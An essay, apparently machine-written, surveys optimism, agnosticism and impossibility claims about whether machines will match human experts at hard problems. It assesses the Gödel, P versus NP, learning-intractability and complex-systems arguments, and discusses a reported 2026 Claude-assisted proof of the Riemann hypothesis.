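# Optimism and agnosticism about whether machines will match people at hard problems

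## The disagreement and its two questions

Part of the old question of whether machines can think is whether they will ever solve the hardest problems that people can solve, such as theorems and discoveries that take experts years. Techno-optimism is the expectation, or at least the working assumption, that they eventually will. Agnosticism is the view that present evidence does not settle the matter, so one should suspend judgment or keep a wide range of probabilities. Both conflict with the impossibility claim, the view that machines can never match people at some class of problems. "Optimism" here refers only to what machines will be able to do, so an optimist may still dread the result.

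Doron Zeilberger's short essay *Opinion 100* (2009) contains nearly the whole dispute. Zeilberger, a Rutgers University mathematician who regularly posts opinions on his website, attacks what he calls human supremacy, the belief that people are intrinsically superior to computers and always will be. He makes three claims that are easy to confuse.

- A forecast: within two hundred years computers will completely surpass people in mathematics. He professes no opinion about anything else, and allows that people may always be the better gossips.
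- A rejection of alleged proofs: every argument so far that machines must fall short is flawed, including the ones that the physicist Roger Penrose draws from Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the computer scientist Avi Wigderson from the P versus NP problem.
- A claim about the effects of a belief: feeling superior to machines is counter-productive, "regardless of its veracity".

Zeilberger admits that he has no proof that human supremacy is wrong, and he calls the matter "still an open question". He therefore grants the agnostic's main point but still makes the optimist's prediction, which is consistent but means the prediction needs grounds of its own. He points to the exponential growth of computing power and to mathematicians' use of heuristics, rules of thumb that he regards as near-algorithms. Once people have taught these to computers, he argues, the computers will apply them better.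 His prediction depends mostly on this second argument, which assumes that a machine can learn everything a good mathematician does, something nobody had shown in 2009.

His timetable has since shortened a great deal. In the title of a 2016 opinion, in the list *Opinions of Doron Zeilberger*, he went through tic-tac-toe, checkers, chess and Go and said that mathematics was next. By June 2026 he thought that mathematics "is joining Chess and Go" and that "very soon" all but fifty or so professionals would do it only for fun (*Opinion 196*, 2026). He also predicted, in *Opinion 189* (2024), that within a century what is now called mathematics would have a name as derogatory as astrology, because the interesting theorems would have only partly rigorous or empirical support. A machine could therefore surpass people on his terms while doing something that many of his colleagues would not call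 mathematics.

The essay raises two questions. The first is whether uncertainty about what machines can do is a reason to expect them to succeed, or to work as though they will. The second is whether treating human intelligence as special discourages progress. Zeilberger suggests two ways it might. Mathematicians who look down on computers will not work well with them, and the effort people spend on proving famous conjectures unaided could go into training computers to prove them. Neither mechanism depends on whether people really are superior. Both are claims about how researchers behave, and he gives no evidence for either.

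### Who holds what

Optimists became easier to find in late 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that, with the company's model Claude, he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A week later, Yates (2026) wrote in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that people would look back on this as the moment they realized AI had overtaken them in arguably the most difficult mental endeavor. Others were optimistic about whether machines would match people but nearly agnostic about when. In the summer of 2026, before the proof, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and a co-author wrote in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) that they were confident machines would someday have the creativity that novel mathematics requires. They did not know whether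 that would take months, years or decades, but guessed "sooner rather than later".

The technology analyst Benedict Evans states the agnostic position plainly in *Ways to think about AGI* (2024). He knows of no law of physics that forbids artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across a wide range of tasks. But he points out that nobody has a theory of what general intelligence is, or of why language models (the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT) work as well as they do. He contrasts this with the Apollo program, whose engineers could calculate the thrust needed to carry a given weight to the moon. With AI, people can see the rocket climbing but don't know how far away the moon is. He thinks surveying experts doesn't help much, because an average of uncertain opinions is still uncertain.

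The Riemann proof did not end this attitude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, from November 2026, takes seriously both the possibility that superintelligence is close and the possibility that models will solve the toughest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. It says "nobody knows for sure" whether the result foreshadows faster progress in AI generally. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who argues for wide error bars on the future of language models, is an agnostic who gives probabilities rather than withholding judgment.

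The impossibility claim has current defenders too. In the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) hold that an AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. They argued in the first edition (2022) that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it run inside a computer.

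Optimists and agnostics can agree that arguments of this sort fail, but they disagree about how much follows. Refuting a supposed proof that something is impossible mostly returns the question to where it stood before the proof. It may also favor optimism slightly, because if machines could never match people, somebody might have managed to prove it by now. Suppose a person starts at even odds and thinks that, if the impossibility claim were true, there was a one-in-five chance that a valid proof would have turned up. The absence of one should then raise her confidence that machines can match people from 50 percent to about 56 percent (0.5 / [0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8]). To become much more confident, she would need evidence of another kind.

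Human exceptionalism is the view that some human problem-solving ability differs in kind from anything a machine can have. It is similar to the impossibility claim but does not imply it. A machine without that ability might still solve the same problems in another way, as chess programs do by searching through enormous numbers of positions.

### What counts as matching people

A hard problem here is one that takes human experts long and original effort. Open problems are the clearest examples, since they have no known solution for a machine to copy. Matching human competence means solving the same range of problems as human experts, under stated limits on time, cost and human help. Whether a machine meets this standard often depends on those limits.

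Whether a machine has matched people can depend on how much human help the standard allows. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he steered the project toward a promising approach and that Claude then made advances beyond his own command of some of the mathematics. Claude met the standard on this problem if an expert may choose the direction, but the episode does not show that it could have done so alone.

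Reliability matters as well. In a keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out that a system with 70 percent accuracy may succeed every time on 70 percent of the tasks, so people can safely hand it those tasks, or it may fail unpredictably three times in ten on any of them. His team also measured how well systems cope with small changes in their environment, whether they can tell when they have failed, and how much damage a failure does. Over roughly two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. We would not judge a human worker competent on accuracy alone, so anyone who counts only solved problems will think machines are closer to people than an employer would.

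People also disagree about what a solution is for. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight, and by that definition Claude has not produced one. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, compares the result to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. These are fair descriptions of what many mathematicians value, but they are weaker evidence about what machines can do, because the hypothesis now has an answer and the definition does not rule out a later machine writing a proof that people can follow.

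The answer may also differ between fields, largely because solutions are easier to check in some fields than in others. A problem is checkable if people or programs can verify a proposed solution far more easily than they can find one. Mathematics has many such problems, particularly now that mathematicians write formal proofs in languages such as Lean so that a program can check every step. Alpöge's proof ran to about 17 million lines, and International Business Times reports that members of the Lean community certified it within a day. Narayanan thinks AI is still much better at tasks that can be verified than at tasks that can't, such as creative ones, though he presents his explanation for the gap as a set of hypotheses.

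Not all of mathematics can be checked this way, because no program can certify that a question was worth asking. After one round of results in 2026, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that his company's model was not yet building new branches of mathematics (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge). A mathematician writing in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026) gives the example of compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets an MRI machine build an image from far fewer scans. He believes that inventing it depended on asking the right questions, and that current AI would most likely not have managed it alone. This is an expert's judgment that nobody has tested.

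In the sciences, checking an answer often requires an experiment that can't be rushed. Narayanan notes that clinical trials can require thousands of patients and ten to fifteen years. Chaos theory also rules out precise weather forecasts a year ahead. These limits apply to machines and people alike, so they are a stronger argument against miraculous superintelligence than against a machine ever matching a scientist.

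Practical judgment, such as a manager's or a designer's, is the least clear case because people disagree about what counts as success. The economist Daron Acemoglu, cited in Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), argues that without good information about outcomes, AI models will mostly learn from what people did in similar circumstances, and so will not do better than people. Even if he is right, his argument still allows for machines that reliably match people.

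### Whether anyone can predict this at all

Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University, ask whether AGI will transform society. This is a somewhat different question, since a machine could prove many theorems without transforming society. Their way of sorting people is still useful because it separates what someone expects from how far ahead that person thinks anyone can predict.

"Transformationalists" expect AI to change society profoundly. Strong transformationalists think this is inevitable. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, accepts that each technology levels off, but argues that its successors take over and keep the overall growth exponential. Weak transformationalists think the change is likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, says it depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and he does not claim that either is guaranteed.

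"Skeptics" doubt that AI will live up to such expectations. Weak skeptics make long-range forecasts but prefer a different curve. Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's long-standing opponent, fits S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. This method is not obviously safer. In 2005 he expected internet use to stabilize at around 72 percent, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 percent and rising. Strong skeptics reject long-range forecasting altogether. The philosopher Margaret Boden doubts the value of thinking so far ahead, and Acemoglu deliberately limited his own estimates of AI's effects to ten years.

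But the category of strong skeptic also includes the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn, who argued that biological minds have something machines cannot have. These skeptics need to be separated in this dispute, because Boden and Acemoglu are close to agnosticism, while Searle's position is a version of the impossibility claim, which is a prediction about the entire future.

Fisher and Severini find three disagreements behind the camps: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and we could recognize it, what time frame suits technological prediction, and whether innovation will accelerate, hold steady or stall. They think science can't prove an answer to any of these, and that believers in imminent AGI carry a heavy burden because they need favorable answers to all three. An optimist about hard problems carries a lighter burden, because she only needs growth to continue until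 it reaches human ability, even if it isn't exponential, and in a field where answers can be checked she can recognize success without a theory of intelligence.

They also write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. On this account, confidence in machines speeds up their development by setting off a race. This is compatible with Zeilberger's view that confidence in human superiority slows that development down.

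### What could settle each question

The kinds of evidence on whether uncertainty justifies optimism differ in how much they can establish. A valid proof of impossibility would settle the question for the class of problems it covered. Arguments that a machine could do anything a person can do show, at most, that nothing in logic or physics forbids such a machine. Evans already accepts this but remains agnostic, because possibility in principle does not show when, or whether, anyone will build one.

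The record of past forecasts shows how much to trust confident predictions, including predictions that machines will take a very long time to match people. Controlled tests show what machines can do now on problems chosen beforehand and under stated limits, but an optimist still has to extrapolate from them. Open problems come closest to what is in dispute, but the cases people hear about are not a representative sample. People hear about the problems that machines solved far more often than the ones on which they got nowhere, and most of the celebrated cases have answers that can be checked.

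None of this is much evidence about whether treating human intelligence as special discourages progress. Even if machines match people at everything, the doubts of generations of researchers could have delayed that by decades or not at all. The evidence has to come from history and psychology: what researchers who thought people were special chose to work on, what they declined to fund or publish, and how people treat work once they learn that a machine produced it.

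## Proofs offered that machines must fall short

To prove that machines can never match people, one must identify something no machine can do and show that people can do it. The two best-known arguments for human superiority start from mathematical theorems that establish the first point, but they fail to establish the second. Two newer arguments start from limits on learning and on mathematical modeling, but it is doubtful whether those limits apply to the machines in question.

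### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician's insight

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that formal systems have limits. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, precise enough for a program to check every step. For any such system, F, that includes ordinary arithmetic, Gödel constructed a statement about whole numbers, G, that is true exactly when F has no proof of it. If F had a proof of G, F could also prove that this proof exists, which amounts to proving that G is false. F would then be inconsistent, meaning that it proves both a statement and its negation. So a consistent F has no proof of G, which makes G true. Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

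The philosopher John Lucas, and later Roger Penrose in two books, concluded that no machine can equal a human mathematician. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, summarizes their argument, which comes to this:

1. A machine that does mathematics by fixed rules is equivalent to some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, it can't prove its own statement G.
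3. A human mathematician who studies F can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the machine can't, whichever machine it is.

The problem is in step 3. Gödel's proof shows the mathematician that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, but F can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that F is consistent. She may have good reason to think a simple system is consistent. But the argument has to cover the system that matches everything she can prove, and to know that this system is consistent, she would have to know that her own mathematical reasoning is consistent. Mathematicians have no guarantee of that. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, published a system of axioms in which Bertrand Russell then found a contradiction.

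Gödel's proof therefore does not rule out a machine equivalent to a particular mathematician. The machine's rules might be so long and complicated that she would not recognize them as a description of herself, and could not verify that they were sound even if she did.

Alan Turing answered what he called the "mathematical objection" in 1950, before Lucas or Penrose had written on the subject. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* he conceded that for any given machine there are questions it will get wrong or never answer, but he replied that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers themselves, and that outdoing one machine is not the same as outdoing all of them at once. For example, a second machine with all of F's axioms plus G could prove G immediately, although it would have an unprovable statement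 of its own.

Aaronson adds that a machine doesn't have to work within a system known to be free of error. If we let computers make occasional mistakes, as we let people, the incompleteness theorem is no longer relevant. This point matters more now than when he wrote it, because language models make many mistakes. A programmer could also have a computer say that it believes F is consistent and defend that belief under questioning. Lucas and Penrose would presumably reply that the computer doesn't really understand what it is saying. But their argument was interesting because it claimed to identify a task that people can do and machines can't, and this reply doesn't identify one.

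He also objects more generally to using computability theorems in this way. Suppose that two people never exchange more than 10^20 bits before one of them decides that the other is a thinking being. A table could then list every possible conversation up to that length, with the reply a particular person would give at each point. The table would be far too big to fit in the observable universe, but it is finite, so in the mathematical sense a computer could follow it. Therefore no theorem about computability can show that a machine could never converse as a person does. Penrose responded that such a table would contain the right answers only by an absurd coincidence. That is true, but in saying so he concedes that the obstacle isn't computability.

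Penrose goes further, according to Guerzhoy (2026) in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, and proposes that human thought may be some kind of computation that a Turing machine, the standard idealization of a computer, could not carry out. He could be right about the brain, but without step 3, Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think so.

Zeilberger rejects the argument for a more radical reason. He denies that infinite collections exist, so he considers "undecidable" statements meaningless, rather than true but beyond the reach of machines. Few mathematicians would agree with him, but the ordinary reply to the argument works even if infinite collections exist.

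Even if the argument succeeded, it would have little bearing on the usual sort of hard problem. Mathematicians normally want a proof from standard axioms. If one exists, a computer can find it by going through all strings of symbols, shortest first, and checking whether each is a valid proof, but this would take too long to be practical.

### P versus NP and the automation of creativity

Gödel raised the question of how long it takes to find a proof in a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses. A computer could find out whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by trying every string, which takes about 2^n steps if the symbols are zeros and ones. With n at 1,000, the universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the computer finished. Gödel asked whether a much faster method might exist. He thought that if the time grew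 only in proportion to n or n², machines could completely replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms.

This is essentially the P versus NP problem. In *Knowledge, Creativity and P versus NP*, Wigderson (2009) defines P as the tasks for which one can efficiently compute a solution, and NP as those for which one can efficiently verify a supplied solution. "Efficiently" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³, which rules out growth like 2^n. Every task in P is also in NP. The open question is whether every problem with easily checked answers also has easily found ones.

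Checking one answer to a logic puzzle can be much faster than trying them all. A puzzle might have 100 variables, each either yes or no, and 400 conditions such as "A is yes, or B is no, or C is yes". To check an answer, a computer looks up the three values in each condition and stops if a condition fails, which takes at most 1,200 lookups. But there are 2^100 possible answers, or about 1.27 × 10^30. A computer that tried a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe, and each additional variable would double the time.

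Puzzles of this kind are NP-complete, meaning that an efficient method for solving them would yield an efficient method for every problem in NP. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as difficult as these. Wigderson's example is fitting suitcases into the trunk of a car. One can translate the search for a proof of Fermat's last theorem into a set of suitcase sizes, pack the trunk, and translate the packing back into a proof. If P equaled NP, a short program could take any mathematical statement and any page limit and quickly produce a proof within that limit, if one existed. Wigderson therefore suggests that "Does P = NP?" is the mathematical form of the question "Can creativity be automated?"

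Nearly all complexity theorists expect that P does not equal NP, although nobody has proved it. Zeilberger reads Wigderson as concluding from this that people have a creativity that machines lack, because machines can check proofs but can't efficiently find them, while people like Andrew Wiles do find them. Zeilberger (2006), in *Opinion 76*, had already quoted a passage from a talk Wigderson gave that year, according to which great proofs seem to require a leap that not everyone can make, "let alone, by a simple mechanical device".

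The reading is not quite fair, because in that passage Wigderson was giving a psychological reason why people doubt that P equals NP. His 2009 essay, which he lists on his website as "a very informal draft", comes close to rejecting human exceptionalism. He writes that all the evidence shows the brain to be an efficient computational device, and that any problem a brain has solved was by definition efficiently solvable. The creativity he asks about is "complete, universal creativity", the ability to solve every task whose solutions one can recognize. Wiles doesn't meet that standard either, and if P does not equal NP, no person or machine does.

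In one remark in the essay that leans the other way, Wigderson jokes that if P does not equal NP, scientists, engineers and mathematicians "don't need to look for new jobs". That doesn't follow. Discovery would remain slow and would still depend on new ideas, but P not equaling NP wouldn't imply that the ideas have to come from people.

Zeilberger agrees that P probably doesn't equal NP, but denies that this matters when comparing computers with mathematicians. Wiles and Agatha Christie's Miss Marple solve their cases with heuristics, which fail on many problems and work on some interesting ones, rather than with an efficient method that works on every problem. Computers can use heuristics too, so P versus NP gives the mathematician no advantage. A few problems, such as counting the 100-by-100 Latin squares, will stay out of reach for both.

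The theory also establishes less about individual problems than the argument needs. NP-hardness describes a problem's worst cases. A program that solved 99.9 percent of all logic puzzles in a second, and ran practically forever on the rest, would not show that P equals NP. Wigderson himself notes that trunk packing may be easy in typical cases and only rarely require trying almost every arrangement. In practice, programs solve most 100-variable puzzles like the one above very quickly, because they can rule out enormous blocks of answers at once.

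A famous conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis is a single statement, not a family of cases, so the complexity of its proof is, as Zeilberger points out, a constant, though possibly a huge one. Theories about how difficulty grows with size don't apply to a problem whose size doesn't change. Wigderson answers that single problems often belong to larger classes, such as the class of all searches for proofs, which one can study in this way. That is reasonable, but knowing that a class contains extremely hard problems doesn't tell you whether a particular problem is one of them.

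Aaronson sees no reason to believe that people solve NP-complete problems efficiently, and excellent reasons to believe that they don't, though it remains possible that people can do efficiently what computers can't. If people could solve NP-complete problems in general, they should be able to find the prime factors of enormous numbers, because that problem is in NP. But they are worse at it than computers are. Aaronson writes that when complexity theorists call a problem intractable, they generally mean that it looks at least as hard for people as for machines.

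He does leave the human exceptionalist two possible arguments. Tasks like writing great poetry might be hard for computers for reasons unrelated to NP-complete problems. In that case, no efficient program could even recognize great poetry, since otherwise writing it would be a problem in NP. Or people might be unusually good at special cases that have some large-scale pattern. His example is the pigeonhole principle, which says that 1,001 pigeons can't fit into 1,000 holes with at most one pigeon in each. A person sees this at once, but a standard solver given the same problem as a logic puzzle tries one arrangement after another. Researchers have proved that large classes of such programs need exponential time.

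This is a real difference between people and a certain kind of program, but not obviously between people and machines in general. Zeilberger objects that the puzzle is hard only because "n holes" has been replaced with a particular number, and that it becomes trivial again if n is left as a symbol, which computer algebra systems can do. He says much the same about a chess position Penrose used, which beginners solve at a glance but a strong program of the 1990s allegedly could not. Zeilberger's answer was to teach programs to reason about boards of any size, and he had a student working on it. Aaronson argues that anyone who thinks the human advantage is permanent must explain what a "higher-level pattern" is and why no efficient program could ever detect one.

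According to *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, AI and other advances in computing have delivered most of the benefits that P = NP would bring, while cryptographic codes remain unbreakable. If that is roughly right, machines can take over much of what Wigderson called creativity even if P does not equal NP.

### Learning human behavior from examples

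van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, direct their argument at how people build AI now, which is largely by training on examples of human behavior. They accept that a program with human-like cognition might exist. Their claim is that finding one by learning from data is intractable. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site for language studies, gives the result in plain words: without additional assumptions on the class of models, learning even an approximate model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard. The researchers draw a strong conclusion from this. In a talk abstract on the site MathPsych, they describe any AI systems that people build in the short run as "at best decoys".

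The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy restates the theorem in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). A learner receives samples from a distribution, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. It has to find a program of limited length that responds to new situations in human-like ways more often than random guessing would. Suppose there are 1,000 possible responses to a situation and 10 of them are human-like. Guessing succeeds 1 percent of the time, and the learner's program only has to beat that by a margin that doesn't shrink too quickly as situations grow longer. The learner doesn't have to find such a program every time. So the theorem seems to rule out even a barely passable imitation of people.

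The proof works by reduction, showing that anyone who could solve this problem could also solve another that is already known to be hard. In the hard problem, you receive strings of zeros and ones, each labeled 0 or 1, and must decide which of two cases holds. You are guaranteed that either some short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does appreciably better than a coin flip. If you had an efficient learner of the kind described above, you could run it on the samples and test the program it returned. You would conclude that the labels had a pattern if the program beat chance, and that they didn't if repeated attempts failed. Nobody expects an efficient solution to the hard problem, so nobody should expect an efficient learner either.

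Guerzhoy objects that the meaning of D changes during the proof. D starts as the distribution of human behavior, but in the reduction the learner has to handle labels from any distribution, including ones that look nothing like what people do. A learner could predict human behavior very well and still fail at this broader task, because human behavior is highly structured. A person's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess, which alone excludes most of the distributions the proof has to allow. If D really can be anything, the theorem shows only that some functions can't be learned efficiently from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

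He also gives a quick way to test the argument without following the proof. Replacing "AGI" throughout with "recognizing images in ImageNet", a large collection of labeled photographs, leaves the mathematics unchanged. The argument would then prove that no one can train a program to classify those photographs, although researchers had done so by 2012. I find it hard to see how the original argument could be right, because a valid proof can't reach a false conclusion when its premises apply unchanged to the new case.

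Repairing the proof would take more than a better definition of D. One idea is that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behavior would contain unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy doubts this, since people have small working memories and do most long calculations on paper. The learning problem may become easy if the training data include the paper, and unnatural if they don't, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret random key. Another difficulty is that every practical learning method has built-in leanings toward some patterns over others. Image-recognition networks, for example, suit natural photographs. Such leanings are the "additional assumptions" that the theorem leaves out. Nobody knows whether equally suitable ones exist for general intelligence, and Guerzhoy stresses that he hasn't proved that they do.

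In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them was intractable on the assumption that P does not equal NP, then either the assumption is false or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This is a good reason to doubt that every way of producing intelligence is intractable, but a weaker reason to expect training on human text to succeed, because evolution worked differently and had billions of years. Gödel was willing to doubt evolution instead. Aaronson quotes a 1972 letter in which Gödel predicted a mathematical proof that the laws of physics were overwhelmingly unlikely to form a human body within geological time, but no such proof has appeared.

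Even a repaired theorem would cover only machines that learn to behave like people. A system that searches for formal proofs and learns from which ones a checker accepts doesn't need to imitate mathematicians to match their ability.

### Complex systems and non-ergodicity

Landgrebe and Smith defend the thesis of their book in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026). William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, had already set out the book's argument in steps in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). The argument needs the claim that nobody can model a complex system such as the brain. It also needs the premise that human-level intelligence can be engineered only by emulating the brain in software, using a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do.

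They use "complex system" to mean one that evolves, depends on its context, exchanges energy with its surroundings and never settles into a fixed range of possible states. The new paper concentrates on one property of such systems, non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic with respect to some quantity if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking across all possible cases at once. Formally, the average of a quantity X(t) over time approaches the expected value E[X] as the time grows. Rolling a die is ergodic because one person who rolls it a million times will get almost the same average as a million people who roll it once each.

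Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin flip multiplies your wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so mean wealth grows by 5 percent a round. But one win and one loss together multiply your wealth by 0.9, a decline of about 5 percent a round. If many people start with $100 and play 100 rounds, their mean wealth is expected to be about $13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. A few very lucky players account for the high average, and most of the others lose nearly all their money.

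This has a connection with machine learning. Training minimizes a program's errors on a sample of data. In theory, the program will then do well on new data if the sample and the new data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so the data a system receives in use will always differ from its training data, and good results in training don't guarantee good results later.

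The gamble itself is a problem for this argument, because it is non-ergodic and yet a little arithmetic gave both its mean and its typical result two paragraphs ago. A program could simulate it in a few lines. Non-ergodicity therefore doesn't by itself put a process beyond mathematics. The book acknowledges that the simple example doesn't generalize to real complex systems, but then some other property of those systems has to support the conclusion. Rapaport suspects that the support comes from the definition of complex systems. The book describes them as systems that nobody can model well enough for reliable prediction, which comes close to assuming what it sets out to prove. He also points out that the book relies on a textbook that calls complex systems "algorithmic".

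The step about training data also isn't justified. When the future differs from the past, a learning system loses its guarantee of success, but it may still succeed. People have no such guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. As materialists, they also hold that the brain is a physical system. So at least one physical system copes with an unpredictable world without having an exact mathematical model of it. Perhaps no machine could do the same, but the lack of an exact model can't be the reason.

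The remaining claim is that engineers would need a model of the brain. Rapaport answers it by distinguishing emulation, which copies how a system does something, from simulation, which only reproduces what it does. Many AI researchers want simulation. There is also no single brain to copy, since people vary, and a machine would only have to perform somewhere within the human range. It wouldn't have to be perfect either. The book requires self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but people who are far less reliable drive every day, and a fair comparison would count serious accidents by both. Rapaport concludes that the book shows, at most, a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques. Showing a permanent one would require ruling out every technique that anyone might invent, which the book doesn't do.

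Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 paper does make a testable prediction, which is that machines will fail on sequences of symbols absent from their training material. Open problems offer one test, since the training material can't contain a solution that nobody has found. If machines solve open problems in mathematics, Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is an unusually orderly environment, where a proof that a checker accepts today will still pass tomorrow. That describes mathematics fairly, but the reply would give up the claim for many of the hardest problems people work on and keep it for conversation, practical skill and life in an open environment.

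### What remains when the proofs fail

These arguments fail, but their conclusions could still be true. Penrose may be right that thought exceeds ordinary computation, and there may be no practical way to train a machine to human level. The replies also don't establish that machines will reach that level. Guerzhoy says he hasn't proved the opposite of the theorem he criticizes, and he accepts the original paper's point that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

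The lack of a valid proof that machines can never match people leaves the question open, because one would expect to have no proof by now whether or not they can. The earlier calculation, which raised an optimist's confidence from 50 to about 56 percent, assumed a one-in-five chance that a proof would have turned up by now if machines could never match people. That chance now looks too high. As Aaronson explains, mathematicians can't yet prove even that P does not equal NP, a precise statement that almost all of them believe, and they have found large obstacles to proving it. A proof that no efficient program could pass for a person would be harder still, and he sees little hope of one in the current state of knowledge. With a one-in-a-hundred chance instead, the same calculation gives only 50.25 percent.

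## Arguments that a machine could do whatever a person can

Optimists still need a reason to think machines can succeed, even if they have answered every proof that machines must fall short. The most popular reason is that human brains are made of ordinary matter and already solve hard problems. Arguments from physics, evolution and the prospect of copying a brain all build on this fact. They make a good case that a machine could match people, but a much weaker case that one will.

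### The brain as something a computer can simulate

In the 1930s Turing described a universal machine, a single device that could carry out any step-by-step procedure if someone gave it the right program. His grounds for saying "any" were informal, and he admitted that they were appeals to intuition. The physicist David Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, put a claim about physics in their place. According to what is now known as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. "Perfectly" means that no experiment on the inputs and outputs could tell the two apart. The argument for machines then runs as follows:

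1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as closely as anyone likes.
3. A close enough simulation of a brain would solve the problems that the brain solves.
4. So a computer could solve any problem that a person can.

The second premise is weaker than Deutsch's principle, which requires perfect simulation. In classical physics an object's position can take any of a continuum of values, but a computer accepts only finite inputs, so an ordinary computer could never simulate a classical object perfectly. Deutsch proposed a universal quantum computer, which he argued was compatible with the strict principle. In *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing*, the computer scientist Michael Nielsen (2015) says the principle probably has to allow for approximation. An approximate simulation should be good enough for brains, which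 tolerate small disturbances such as a one-degree change in room temperature.

Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture and not a theorem. They are right, and Deutsch called it an empirical assertion, similar in status to the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute it, but physicists would have to give it up if a well-tested theory contradicted it. Nielsen reported that, as of 2015, nobody had derived it from the laws of physics, partly because nobody knew how to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity. The physicist John Preskill and his collaborators had shown how a quantum computer could efficiently simulate some simple theories related to the Standard Model of particle physics, but not the full model.

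Most of these gaps concern things like evaporating black holes. They would matter for brains if Penrose were right that thought depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. But the philosopher David Chalmers points out in *The Singularity* (2010) that even then, engineers might build an artificial device that uses the same processes. If the principle failed for brains, a program on an ordinary computer might never match people, but some other machine still could.

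Landgrebe and Smith's objection about information is more serious. A simulation needs the brain's starting state and the equations that govern it. These must cover about 10^26 interacting particles and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody can ever get all this, not that the brain's behavior would be uncomputable if someone had it. Their argument is therefore compatible with a machine being possible in principle.

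Probably nobody will ever copy a brain particle by particle, but that may not be necessary, because those who hope to copy brains usually mean to model neurons. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) give estimates of the computation needed. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million, and a more detailed one takes a thousand to ten thousand times more than that. A brain with 10^11 neurons would therefore take between 10^14 and about 10^21 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 performed 10^16.

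The range is so wide because nobody knows how much detail a copy of a brain needs. Landgrebe and Smith note that intoxication and psychiatric illness impair thought even though they disturb only part of the system, and infer that intelligence requires all of it. But some disturbances can matter without every particle mattering. Even a neuron-level copy would require measuring the hundreds of trillions of connections in a particular brain, so the objection is a good reason not to expect a copied brain soon.

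They also object that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment, since it would follow only one path through an unpredictable world. But a living brain isn't a predictive model of the world in that sense either. A simulated mathematician with access to the same books and colleagues as the original would have to work on her problem without forecasting her surroundings. The objection would matter if the goal were to predict what the original mathematician will do next year.

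Speed is another practical difficulty. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly points out that computers are equivalent only if we ignore time and memory. A simulation that needed a thousand years for a day's thought would be useless for almost everything, but one that ran ten times slower than a person could still prove theorems, even if it was too slow for normal conversation. Kelly concludes that only something very like human tissue could think in a very human way in real time. That would follow if other hardware were always much slower, which nobody has shown.

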